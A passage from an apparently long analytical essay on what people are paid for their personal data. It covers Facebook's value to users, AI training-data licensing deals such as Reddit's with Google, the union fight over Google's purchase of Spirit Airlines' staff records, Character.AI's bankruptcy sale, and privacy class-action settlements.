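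A direct test would be to ask one group how much they would accept for their own data, and another how much each person would accept in a deal covering everyone like them. People who don't mind sharing their data should ask for about the same in both groups. People who sell cheaply because others have already sold should ask for much more in the second. None of the experiments here did this, so it is still unknown how much of the low price comes from the data externality. The externality cannot explain all of it, since participants in the shop study could keep their details from a particular shop by using the other one. Of the possible explanations, uncertainty has the best direct support so far.

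### What companies have paid

Some companies do pay people for data. Nielsen rewards panel members for access to their browsing and purchases. Zhang, Beltrán and Liu (2023), in *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces*, mention Datacoup, a start-up that paid people a monthly fee for access to their online accounts. In 2014 the fee was around $8. In January 2019 the news site TechCrunch revealed that Facebook had been paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app that could see nearly everything they did on their phones.

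A payment of $20 a month is $240 a year, more than three times what Meta now earns from an average user. This doesn't mean every user could get as much. Facebook was paying to see what people did on other companies' services, since it already knew what they did on its own. It also needed only a sample, as did the smartwatch company in Lin's simulation. Panel members get a decent price because the company can't take their data without asking and there are few of them.

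### What a free service is worth to its users

Platforms say they compensate everyone else with services. Economists measure the value of these services by *consumer surplus*, which *How much is social media worth?* defines as the most a person would pay for something minus what they do pay. For a free service, the surplus is the full amount the person would be willing to pay.

In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) made each person a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a randomly chosen sum to give up Facebook for a month. They used the share who accepted at each price to estimate how much people value the service. The median for American users was about $48 a month.

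An earlier version of the study put the median at $38, according to Boing Boing's *Facebook is worth much less to its users than search and email* (2018). A fifth of users valued Facebook at less than a dollar a month. The economists also estimated, using a less rigorous method, that the typical American would want $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, but few people can have much idea what such a year would be like.

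A much larger study supports the Facebook figure. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) asked 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries in the spring of 2022 whether they would leave Facebook for a month in exchange for an amount between $5 and $100. The median valuation was about $31 a month overall and $49 in the United States. Meta ran the survey on its own site, and four of the seven authors work there. The researchers emailed real offers to 381 people who had said yes; 170 accepted, and 113 of them stayed away for the month. Some of the rest probably never saw the email, but others may have found that they valued Facebook more than they had thought.

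The main purpose of this study was to find out how much advertising bothers people. Since 2013 Facebook has kept a random 0.5 percent of its users free of advertisements in their news feeds. These users valued the service at $31.95 a month, against $31.04 for other users, a difference that is not statistically significant. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a gap of more than about $3. So advertisements seem either to bother users little or to help them about as much as they annoy them. But the experiment removed only the advertisements, not the data collection, so it provides little evidence about the harm of being tracked.

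### Are free services fair pay?

Users get far more value from Facebook than Meta earns from them. The median user in the 2022 survey valued Facebook at about $370 a year, and the median American at nearly $590. Meta's revenue from all four of its apps is $67 per person, and its operating profit in 2025 was about $23 per person. The survey covered mostly rich countries while the revenue figures cover the world, but adjusting for that would not change which side gains more. Judged by their share of the gains, users seem to have most of the bargaining power already. The service they receive also costs almost nothing to deliver, and a person who posts little and never clicks on an advertisement gets the same service as everyone else.

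A large consumer surplus doesn't show that a price is fair. Many people would pay thousands of dollars a year to keep their tap water, but that wouldn't justify a water company asking them for a month's unpaid work. Whether a price is fair also depends on what the company spends to supply the water. Meta's total spending in 2025 was $33 per user, including what it spent on selling advertisements and developing headsets.

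Much of what people value on Facebook also comes from other users. If someone would want $31 to leave for a month because their family posts photographs there, the family has created a good part of that value. Counting all of the value as a payment from Meta credits the company with the users' own work. Some of the value may not be a benefit. The students whom Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied wanted money to quit TikTok on their own, but would have paid for everyone to quit together. Surplus estimated this way is a poor measure of what people gain from a service they wish didn't exist.

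Averages also hide users who get a bad deal. The fifth of users who valued Facebook at less than a dollar a month gave up their data on the same terms as those who valued it much more.

How good the deal is for users depends mostly on the alternative. There is good experimental evidence that most users are clearly better off than they would be without Facebook. But a representative would usually ask Meta for the same service with less tracking, or with a payment, rather than ask it to shut Facebook down. Compared with that alternative, it is much less clear what users get in return for the extra data. Someone who agrees to more tracking than Facebook needs to run may get slightly better recommendations, or nothing. None of the experiments covered here measured the monetary value of that part of the exchange.

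For most individuals the money at stake is small. Even if Meta had paid its entire 2025 operating profit to its users, the average user would have received less than 50 cents a week. An organisation that negotiated for all users would have much more at stake. A tenth of that profit is only $2.33 a year per person, but paid into one fund it would come to $8.3 billion a year.

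## Who is paid when users' data is sold to train AI

When an AI developer buys text or images for training, the money goes to whoever holds the rights. In most publicly known deals, that isn't the person who wrote the text or took the picture. These payments are easier to measure than Meta's profit from users' data, which nobody can calculate exactly because Meta earns its money mainly from advertising.

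### What developers buy, and how they get it

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers want posts and articles for breadth, images and video for models that handle pictures, and conversations to teach a chatbot how to reply.

AI companies can get much of this data by scraping, which means using a program to copy public web pages. Scraping involves no contract or payment, but American courts have not decided when it is lawful. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes two rulings from 2025. One court held that the "fair use" exception to copyright allowed Anthropic to train on books it had bought, but not on copies from pirate websites. Anthropic later settled with the book authors. Another court accepted Meta's use of pirated books, but warned that better evidence might have changed the result.

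Developers can also buy a licence from the platform or publisher that hosts the material. A licence removes the legal risk and can bring a steady supply of new posts. Their third source of data is their own users, who type questions, drafts and confessions into their chatbots.

In 2026 the search for data extended to office records. According to the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报 (*报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了*, 2026), the data supplier Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of a start-up called Warmly, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to another company. Mercor wanted chat messages, files, code history and transcripts of staff meetings, but Warmly's founder refused. An AI system meant to do office work can learn from such records because together they show how people get a job done from start to finish. For example, a support ticket describes a login problem, a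 chat shows engineers working out the cause, an email gives the fix, and the code history shows the change.

The same newspaper reports that Protege, which helps companies sell internal data, had handled at least $100 million of deals by August 2026, compared with about $30 million a year earlier. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a WIRED investigation, describes brokers' pitches mentioning fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million. Completed sales can be much smaller. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups shut down, arranged nearly 100 sales in a year at $10,000 to $100,000 per company, according to TechSpot. Futurism's *Whale Fall* puts the total at just over $1 million, so most payouts must have been near the bottom of that range.

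The money from these sales went to the founders of the companies that sold the data. One seller was cielo24, a captioning company whose chief executive sold 13 years of chat jokes, work tickets and staff emails, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. An employer generally owns what its staff write at work and can sell it without asking them.

Data companies promise to *de-identify* records, which means removing or altering details that tie them to named people. A lawyer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quoted in its *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, doubts that this can fully solve the privacy problem. EPIC has backed a flight attendants' union that is fighting a data sale of this kind by Spirit Airlines.

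### Who gets the money in the deals we know about

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, collected 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025, using company announcements, securities filings and press reports. They distinguish five ways of paying:

| Method | What the developer gets | Example | What the person who made the data gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | Single books, songs or minutes of video | HarperCollins books at $5,000 a title | Half, for the book's author |
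| Licence for a whole collection | Access to an archive or feed for a fixed time | Reddit's posts, for about $60 million a year | Nothing, for Reddit's users |
| Payment for a service | Labelling or cleaning of existing data | Scale AI's labelling platform | A fee, for the labeller |
| Commissioning | New material made to order | Mercor's experts | An hourly rate |
| Implicit exchange | Data from people using a service | Conversations with a chatbot | A free or cheap service |

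Free public collections, such as the web archive Common Crawl, hold down the price of other training data, because a developer won't pay much for text that closely resembles what it can download free.

By one count, only 7 of 24 deals paid the people who created the data. The other 17 are described as rewarding only intermediaries, which is too strong, because the list behind the count marks seven of them as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. The list also includes some transactions that weren't really sales of data, such as Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of a stake in Scale AI. Still, among the deals listed, licences for whole archives rarely pay creators, while purchases of single works often do.

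A larger collection of deals supports the same conclusion. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly reported deals, six of which mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. It counts $677.3 million in disclosed payments and says that creators' royalties round to almost zero. But five of the six revenue-sharing deals don't disclose an amount, and the sixth discloses only $2,500 per book, so nobody outside the companies knows what creators received in total. The count of six out of 73 is better evidence than the dollar comparison, although four of the 73 entries are legal disputes rather than agreements.

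Both collections miss private deals and lean towards large American companies.

### What Reddit's users would get

In February 2024, news broke that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. The deal isn't exclusive, and Reddit licensed posts to OpenAI the same year. By early 2024 Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million, according to Jia and colleagues, and it paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

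Reddit can sell Google access to users' posts without paying the writers because its user agreement gives it a royalty-free, irrevocable licence to every post. Reddit owes the writer nothing, however much it earns from the post, and the writer can't later withdraw permission. The writer still owns the copyright, but has already given Reddit the rights that Google is paying for.

Reddit had about 116 million daily users in late 2025. Most forum visitors read without writing, so the table also shows the payment if only some users had a claim. The last column assumes that Reddit keeps half, as HarperCollins does with books.

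| Who shares Google's payment | Each person's share of $60 million a year | If Reddit keeps half |
|---|---|---|
| All daily users | $0.52 | $0.26 |
| One in ten | $5.17 | $2.59 |
| One in a hundred | $51.72 | $25.86 |

Reddit's archive goes back to 2005, so many more people could have a claim than visit in a day. However, Google isn't the only customer, and if all of Reddit's $48 million in "other revenue" for the third quarter of 2026 came from data licences, these payments would be about three times as large. They would still be trivial for nearly everyone, but a regular contributor who has spent years answering technical questions might get enough to notice.

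### Three reasons the writer is left out

Jia and colleagues blame three defects in the market. Suppose a retired heating engineer explains on a forum how to stop a certain boiler from cutting out, and the explanation ends up in a training dataset.

The engineer's name may not stay attached to the explanation. *Provenance*, the record of where a piece of data came from and on what terms, often disappears when people copy data. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, in which over 70 percent lacked licence information and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. Training then reduces the explanation to tiny adjustments in a model's parameters. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that commercial developers don't disclose their training data, and that tracing a chatbot's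 answer back to its sources is still largely unsolved. The engineer therefore can't prove that the explanation was used, and a developer that wanted to pay wouldn't know whom to pay.

This explanation fits scraped text better than licensed text. Reddit, for example, knows which account wrote each post and could at least credit that account with a share of the licence fee.

Reddit doesn't have to pay the engineer, because of the second defect, unequal bargaining power. The engineer accepted Reddit's terms with a click, years before anyone wanted the posts for AI, and can no longer refuse. Reddit now negotiates with Google over millions of posts at once. The buying side is also concentrated. OpenAI, Microsoft (its partner), Google and the search company Perplexity account for more than 40 percent of the 73 deals.

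The third defect is poor price discovery. The market has no good way to establish what a piece of data is worth. Many licences are lump sums. For example, the news publisher News Corp gets about $250 million from OpenAI over five years, and no published term gives its journalists more if their articles are especially useful. A single price for an archive doesn't show the value of one boiler repair. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also point out that buyers need to examine data to judge it, but can copy it once they have seen it. A large developer can avoid this problem by training a small model on a sample and measuring the improvement. The engineer can't run such a test and so doesn't know what price to ask.

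Jia and colleagues argue that the three defects reinforce one another, so reform has to address them together. A creator can't bargain without provenance, weak bargaining leads to lump sums, and once a lump sum is paid, the creator has no reason to keep records in order. That seems right for the open web, but for a licence like Reddit's, bargaining power matters most. Even if a perfect test valued the engineer's explanation at $40, the platform would be entitled to the money. Book authors, who have a publishing contract and often an agent, get half of HarperCollins's fee, even though lost provenance and crude prices affect books too.

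### Chats that train the next model

A chatbot's developer doesn't need to find or license its users' conversations. It sets the terms of use and the default for users who never open the settings.

Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that some services train on users' data only with permission, while others do so unless the user opts out. Google announced in July 2026 that it would train on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out. Some services offer temporary chats that they don't use for training. Apple processes requests on the user's device where it can, and says it can't read the requests it sends to its servers.

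Refusing to let a company train AI on one's data doesn't rule out other uses of it. Meta says it can use conversations with its assistant to personalise advertisements, though not conversations about health, politics or religion. OpenAI has introduced an optional feature that records the apps and websites a person uses. Users may therefore have to check separate rules on training, memory and advertising to find out what a company does with a conversation.

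Few users seem to realise that people may read what they type. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible replies. In some of the prompts, users ask ChatGPT to keep a secret. The contractor doesn't see a username, but may see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which sometimes includes where the user lives. OpenAI uses software to remove personal details from the conversations, but acknowledges that the software misses some. Anthropic told Cox's publication, 404 Media, that it also uses human review to improve its models.

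Two people contribute to each of these ratings. A user describes a problem to ChatGPT, such as a troubled marriage or a letter from the tax office, and a rater judges the replies. OpenAI pays the rater but not the user, who gets the use of ChatGPT and may be paying for it.

### People who are paid for similar material

AI developers do pay people when they need data that doesn't exist yet. Mercor recruits specialists to produce training material for AI companies, and in 2025 its annualised revenue was $450 million. The specialists earn an hourly rate, and Mercor adds a charge for organising and checking their work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

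One bookkeeper spends an afternoon explaining to an AI company how to sort out a disputed invoice, and sends a bill. Another explained the same thing to a colleague by email three years ago, and the employer has now sold the emails. The second bookkeeper earned a wage at the time but gets nothing from the sale. The two explanations may be equally useful, but the second bookkeeper, unlike the first, had no chance to refuse.

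AI companies have offered YouTube creators $1 to $4 a minute for their unpublished footage, or $600 to $2,400 for ten hours. The creators' published videos may be better, but developers can try to scrape those instead of paying for them.

People who label data are paid, but *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found low pay on labeling platforms. These workers can refuse a task, but each faces a few large buyers, and someone else is often willing to do the work for less.

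### Does one person's text add anything?

Developers can reasonably tell anyone who asks for a share that one person's writing is worth very little to them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas estimate the supply of public internet text at about 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of words that a model reads. Someone who has posted 10,000 words has contributed roughly 13,000 tokens, or less than one part in a billion. If a developer divided $1 billion among all writers by length, this person would get about 87 cents. The developer would lose even less than that if the posts disappeared, because other people have written much the same thing, as the test without opted-out websites suggested.

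Jia and colleagues accept part of this. They concede that where many people can supply the same data, developers may choose the cheapest, and they leave the problem open. They also accept that a free service can be fair payment for the data it needs. They object to uses beyond that need, such as when a forum sells its users' conversations to a company the users have never dealt with.

However, the small size of each user's contribution doesn't fully explain why users aren't paid. A book of 100,000 words is also a negligible part of 15 trillion tokens, yet HarperCollins gets $5,000 for it. At that rate, 10,000 words would be worth $500. A forum post shouldn't fetch the same rate, because the book is probably better written and the fee also buys safety from a lawsuit. A single record's low marginal value explains why its writer can't get much by bargaining alone, but not why Reddit should keep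 all of the $60 million, which is what the posts together are worth to Google.

### Will people stop producing data if nobody pays them?

Many critics warn that if creators get nothing for their work, they will create less, leaving developers with less new data and making later models worse. This is plausible for some kinds of data, but two of the papers often cited to support it prove less than they seem to.

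Zhang and colleagues model developers who repeatedly buy data from the people who label it. In their simulations, a seller paid 90 percent of the fair price has a 90 percent chance of staying for the next round, and a seller paid half has a 50 percent chance. Only about a third of the sellers paid 90 percent would remain after ten rounds.

Under that rule, a developer that underpays reduces its own gains. In one of the paper's examples, a dataset is worth 2 to the developer in each round, the fair price is 1, and the developer values the next round's gains at 95 percent of this round's. By the paper's formulas, paying the fair price brings the developer a total gain of 20. Paying 0.9 brings only 7.6, because the seller soon leaves, and paying nothing brings a single gain of 2. Larger simulations with two developers and ten sellers gave a similar result, and low prices soon left the developers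 with almost nothing to buy.

But the collapse follows from the assumption that underpaid sellers leave. The published version, *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025), states in its abstract that its analysis shows low pay driving good sellers out. The simulations can't show that, because they include no real sellers. In addition, the sellers in the model are paid workers, who have more reason to leave over pay than someone posting holiday photographs.

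Dai and colleagues study how much effort people put into original work. In their model, each extra unit of effort costs a creator more than the last, so creators work harder only for a higher price. If the price is zero, they make no effort. Property rights raise effort, but not enough when one buyer dominates. For example, if a creator supplies effort equal to the price per unit, and each unit is worth 1 to the developer, a price of 1 maximizes their combined gain but leaves the developer nothing. The developer does best by offering 0.5, which gets it half the effort for a quarter of the money and leaves it a gain of 0.25.

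Creators who follow the crowd come closer to their ideal effort than original creators do. Their work overlaps so much that the ideal effort for each is already low, and the developer gains little by reducing it further. In a large market where everyone is equally conventional, creators supply about 79 percent of the ideal effort, compared with 50 percent for original creators. Dai and colleagues call this the "originality penalty". The dominant buyer discourages a larger share of original work, but this doesn't mean that original work gets a lower price.

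The model also predicts a longer decline. As chatbots improve, ordinary writers rely on them more, so their work becomes more alike and adds less to the next chatbot's training. The price of data falls, original writers leave, and chatbots stop improving however much ordinary text they are trained on. This prediction depends on developers paying one price for all data. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original writers would stay if developers could pay them more. Developers who hire specialists by the hour already do something similar, so the decline seems less likely in medicine or law than in everyday writing.

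The best real-world evidence comes from Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures that anyone may use for free. In August 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs for commercial use, including AI training. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the dataset with those whose pictures weren't. The first group left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40 percent. Professionals and popular photographers reacted more strongly, and photographers with several pictures in the dataset reduced their activity almost twice as much as those with one.

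The photographers withheld new work from the site that had offered their pictures for AI training. They don't seem to have given up photography, since their activity on Instagram didn't change. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue on the same terms would have halved the flow of new pictures.

This is much better evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't measure the effect of non-payment. Unsplash's photographers had been giving their pictures away before the release, and nobody paid them afterwards either. Only the use of the pictures changed. Some photographers may have been happy to help a student with a poster but not a company that might replace them, and we can't tell from the experiment whether paying them would have brought them back.

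Loss of readers can also reduce the supply of writing. Dai and colleagues cite several studies that found a marked fall in Stack Overflow traffic after ChatGPT appeared. The site had never paid people for answers. Programmers could now ask a chatbot, so fewer questions reached the site, and people who enjoyed answering them had a smaller audience. Wührl and colleagues note that many people write to build a reputation or a following, which a chatbot's answer can't give them unless it names its sources. A small royalty would do little for people who write mainly for recognition.

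Developers are most at risk of losing skilled work that people choose to publish and could take elsewhere. That risk gives them a reason to pay photographers, journalists and specialists, some of whom they already pay, but almost no reason to pay for chats. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office wants the explanation and will keep asking even if the company pays nothing for the question.

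## What changed when someone did speak for the people in the data

When a company sells its internal records to an AI developer, the staff who wrote them normally have no say. The sale of Spirit Airlines' records in 2026 went differently because a union objected in court.

### What Google bought from Spirit Airlines

Spirit, an American budget airline, entered bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. Three days later, Judge Sean Lane allowed it to sell its assets to pay its creditors, according to OPB's *Spirit Airlines has stopped flying. Here's what happens next* (2026).

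Besides planes and equipment, Spirit had the records of an entire business. The sale documents list about 100 million emails, 500 million records from the workplace chat service Microsoft Teams, 30 million lines of software code, and files on 175,658 employees going back to 1986 (PPC Land, 2026). Google first offered $5 million, and the data supplier Mercor then offered $7.5 million, Air Data News reports. Google won the auction on 14 August with a bid of $10 million and planned to train AI models on the records.

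Under the contract, an outside firm would de-identify the records before Google received them. Constantin (2026) points out in *Spirit Airlines data* that Google could choose this firm, would pay it and could comment on its methods. The firm also had to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that records about the same person stay linked.

If the firm replaces a flight attendant's name with the code 4417 in every schedule, time card and email, an AI model can still learn how a late schedule change leads to a complaint and a reply. But a former colleague who remembers who worked one flight from a small base can identify 4417 and then read everything else under that code.

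### What the flight attendants' union won

The Association of Flight Attendants had to act fast because objections were due three days after the auction. Its members and staff had found the plan buried in the bankruptcy filings, according to its parent union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA).

The contract's safeguards covered information about consumers and did not mention employees. The union argued that Spirit's data on its employees was far more confidential than its data on customers, yet got less protection. Sara Nelson, the union's president, said publicly that members' data was not for sale, but the union asked the court only to have Spirit remove anything that could identify employees. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that the union did not want to undo the auction or stop Spirit from making money from its data.

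The objection delayed the court hearing, first to September and eventually to November, and the union gained allies in the meantime. The privacy group EPIC filed a brief in its support. In *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, two EPIC lawyers, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), pointed out that employees could not sue if Google broke a promise not to identify them, because they were not parties to the contract. In October, more than 100 members of Congress sent both companies a letter with six requests (Rep. Hoyle's office, 2026).

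On 9 November the union withdrew its objection in return for new terms. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the sale would now exclude health data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. Spirit's other data would go through stricter de-identification, and an independent assessor chosen in consultation with the unions would check the result. Google must also keep the data confidential in a secure environment and may not try to identify anyone in it, according to *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson, 2026).

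The members of Congress had asked the companies to leave out payroll information, time cards, training records, and any emails and chats with information about flight attendants. None of these is on Smalley's list of exclusions, and the 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages stayed in the sale.

Judge Lane approved the sale on 17 November and found that the de-identification procedures complied with data protection law, but how well they will work is uncertain. The head of a privacy company told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset, somebody finds a way to link the records back to people. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell, quoted by PPC Land, noted that Google itself was resisting orders to share search data with competitors by arguing that truly anonymising data is all but impossible.

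### Whether employees received any money

Under the reported terms, employees receive no payment for their data, and the union had told the court that its interest was confidentiality. The $10 million goes to Spirit's estate, the pool of assets from which a bankrupt company pays its creditors.

Some employees are also creditors. In a separate lawsuit, *Dionne et al v. Spirit Aviation Holdings, Inc* (2026), former staff allege that about 17,000 people lost their jobs while Spirit still owed them sick leave and vacation pay. They also claim 60 days' wages because Spirit gave them no notice. Some of Google's money could reach them this way, but it would be repayment of an old debt, not a share of the data's price. Creditors who rank ahead of them may use up the money first.

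Split equally, $10 million would have given each of those 17,000 people about $590, or $57 for each of the 175,658 employee records. Both amounts are far more than a typical Reddit user could expect from Google's licence, mainly because fewer people would share the money.

Google's price stayed at $10 million after the union won its terms. Either the records Google gave up were worth little to it, or it had been willing to pay more from the start. The auction doesn't show which, because Google only had to outbid Mercor.

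### Which passenger data was in the sale

News reports disagreed about whether Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' data included passenger information. *Google is buying all of Spirit Airlines’ data to feed its AI* (Isidore, 2026) and *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) reported that the sale covered booking and frequent flyer information. *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Axios) and *Media Tip Sheet* (George Washington University, 2026) reported that it excluded passenger profiles and the loyalty programme.

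The August sale schedule, as PPC Land describes it, explains most of the disagreement. Spirit excluded 97.5 million customer profiles and 50.2 million loyalty memberships but included 190 million passenger name records (an airline's files on individual bookings) and 7.5 billion transactions. So the first two reports appear to be right about bookings and wrong about frequent-flyer data. The sale probably included a de-identified record of someone's 2019 flight to Orlando, but not their customer profile.

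It is less clear whether the final sale included bookings. According to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026), an official report to the court described passenger databases as excluded. Spirit may have removed the bookings after August, or the description may cover only the profiles. Either way, Spirit may still sell the excluded data, because the August contract preserved its right to sell travel and hospitality companies a customer list showing each traveller's annual spending.

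### An ombudsman for customers but not for staff

That official report came from a *consumer privacy ombudsman*, an independent adviser to an American bankruptcy court on a sale of customers' data. Congress created the role in 2005, after Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' information, tried to sell that information in bankruptcy. The FTC sued, several states objected, and in 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the customer list destroyed.

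Under the 2005 law, a bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids passing on customers' personal information can sell it only after a court hearing and with an ombudsman's involvement, and the judge must consider whether the sale would break other laws. The ombudsman can tell the judge what customers stand to lose or gain and suggest less harmful alternatives, but can't veto the sale or bargain over the price. The law also leaves a large gap, because a sale that follows the company's privacy policy doesn't need an ombudsman, and many policies now reserve the right to transfer data when the business is sold.

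The law covers information that people provide to buy something for personal or household use, which includes a customer's address but not a pilot's payroll record. This probably explains why the ombudsman in the Spirit case recommended approval on behalf of 97 million customers but, as EconoTimes reports, did not assess the risks to employees. Employees needed their union to look after their privacy, while a public official did this for customers without their having to organise.

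### Where the union's leverage came from

Spirit already had every email, so the union could not withhold any data, but it could delay the sale and perhaps persuade the judge to refuse it.

It could do this partly because it already had dues-paying members, lawyers, and staff who read bankruptcy filings before the dispute began. Nobody had to persuade thousands of former colleagues to pay for a campaign that would benefit them whether they paid or not. Olson's problem, which stops most users from organising, had been solved years earlier for a different purpose.

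The union also had a right to be heard, because American bankruptcy law lets creditors and other interested parties object to a bankrupt company's plans. The flight attendants had a labour contract with Spirit, and Spirit owed many of them money. A Reddit user who objects to Reddit's deal with Google has no comparable right to be heard.

Finally, Spirit needed a judge's approval to complete the sale. It had to publish the terms and wait, while its creditors wanted their money and the airline no longer earned anything from flights. By contrast, the captioning company cielo24 needed only a willing buyer when it sold 13 years of staff messages.

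The result is weaker evidence of how the union would have fared with a more expensive demand. Google had always said it did not want personal information, so it could accept stricter de-identification without giving up what it was paying for. Uber and WhatsApp also made concessions when they had little to lose. If the union had demanded half of the $10 million, the money would have come from Google or the creditors, and both would have had good reason to fight the demand. The union's legal position was also untested. Experts in Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* described the questions as novel, and because the parties settled, the judge never had to rule on whether employees can block such a sale.

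### Character.AI's users had attorneys general

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. People tell such chatbots things they might not tell a friend, but users had no union to object when the company put its business up for sale. TechSpot reported in November 2026 that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block the sale of users' chats. Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, can enforce consumer protection law without users having to join anything.

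In early December a buyer won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the service will keep running and user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

The attorneys general may not have won this exception. Character.AI had faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users and had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Minors' data would therefore have brought the buyer substantial legal risk and little revenue.

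The attorneys general also had a harder case than the flight attendants' union. Google wanted Spirit's records for a purpose that had nothing to do with running an airline, so Spirit could remove names without hurting anyone. Character.AI's buyer is taking over a working service, and users who want to continue their conversations need the new owner to keep them linked to the right accounts. For adults, a chance to delete their chats before the transfer, or a ban on using them for anything except the service, might be more useful than removing names.

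Money was hardly the issue, since Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, and $32 million for the whole company comes to roughly $1.60 per user.

### What class actions have paid

In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds all who don't opt out. Nobody would hire a lawyer over $4, but class action lawyers usually take a share of what they win, so they may be willing to take on a hundred million such claims together.

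Book authors have done much better from such cases than users of online services. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. The settlement covers about 482,000 titles, or roughly $3,100 per book before legal fees. Writers of general-interest books normally split this with their publisher. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had already trained.

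In September 2025, a jury in San Francisco ordered Google to pay $425.7 million for collecting data from the phone apps of people who had switched off a tracking setting. The case covered about 98 million people, so the award was $4.34 each before legal fees. The users' lawyers had asked for more than $31 billion. Google said it would appeal.

A book therefore brought in about 700 times as much as a Google user. The book settlement was 3.5 times as large and covered one two-hundredth as many claims. These figures don't explain why so few claims produced so much money.

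The main reason is that copyright law sets a range of damages in advance. The owner of a registered work can claim at least $750 for an infringement, and up to $150,000 if it was wilful, without proving any loss. For 482,000 books, the minimum comes to $362 million and the maximum to $72 billion. Since fair use did not cover the pirated copies, Anthropic also faced a trial it might well lose. Google's users relied on privacy claims with no fixed minimum, so the jury had to decide what a loss of privacy was worth.

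Ownership records helped too, because a book has a title and a known owner, and its copyright can be registered. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies. Many were duplicates, but many other books did not qualify for payment because nobody had registered them in time. Their authors got nothing, however useful the books had been for training, so the payment reflected Anthropic's legal risk more than the value of the text.

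Facebook's settlements support this explanation. In 2022 it agreed to pay $725 million over Cambridge Analytica and other sharing of user data, which was less than $3 for each of the at least 250 million people covered. About 18 million people successfully claimed, and they received about $29 each on average because the money was divided only among them. In Illinois, Facebook paid $650 million for using face recognition on photographs without consent. State law sets damages at $1,000 or more per violation, and about 1.6 million claimants received roughly $400 each. If all of the nearly 7 million people covered had claimed, they would still have received over $90 each before fees. The two settlements involved the same company and many of the same users, but the people protected by fixed damages received many times more.

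Some cases produce limits on data use but no money. In 2024 Google settled a lawsuit over tracking in Chrome's private browsing mode by agreeing to delete or de-identify billions of records and to block third-party cookies in that mode by default for five years. The class received no payment, although its members kept the right to sue individually. The settlement may have been worth more than $4 to people who mainly wanted the tracking to stop.

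### A British claim for 45 million Facebook users

British law has made it difficult to claim compensation for all affected users at once. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected a case against Google on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone owners. Their representative wanted the same sum for everyone, but the court held that under the data protection law of the time each person had to show damage.

Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a competition law academic, instead brought a case under competition law, which allows one representative to claim a total sum for everyone affected unless they opt out. She argues that Facebook abused its dominant position by requiring users to hand over data about what they did elsewhere on the internet. She is seeking more than £2 billion on behalf of about 45 million people, or around £45 each.

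Users have not received the £45 Gormsen claims for them, and the hard part has been calculating what they lost. In 2023 the Competition Appeal Tribunal found her first method inadequate and gave her six months to produce a better one. It let the revised claim proceed in February 2024. Facebook's profits alone can't prove a loss. Gormsen has to show what terms users would have obtained if Facebook had not been able to impose its own. A bargaining agent would have found this out by negotiating.

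### Apple set terms for its customers

The largest change for users came from Apple, which none of them had appointed to represent them. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refuses, Apple withholds the phone's advertising identifier from the app. Before April 2021, tracking was on unless the user found the right setting and turned it off.

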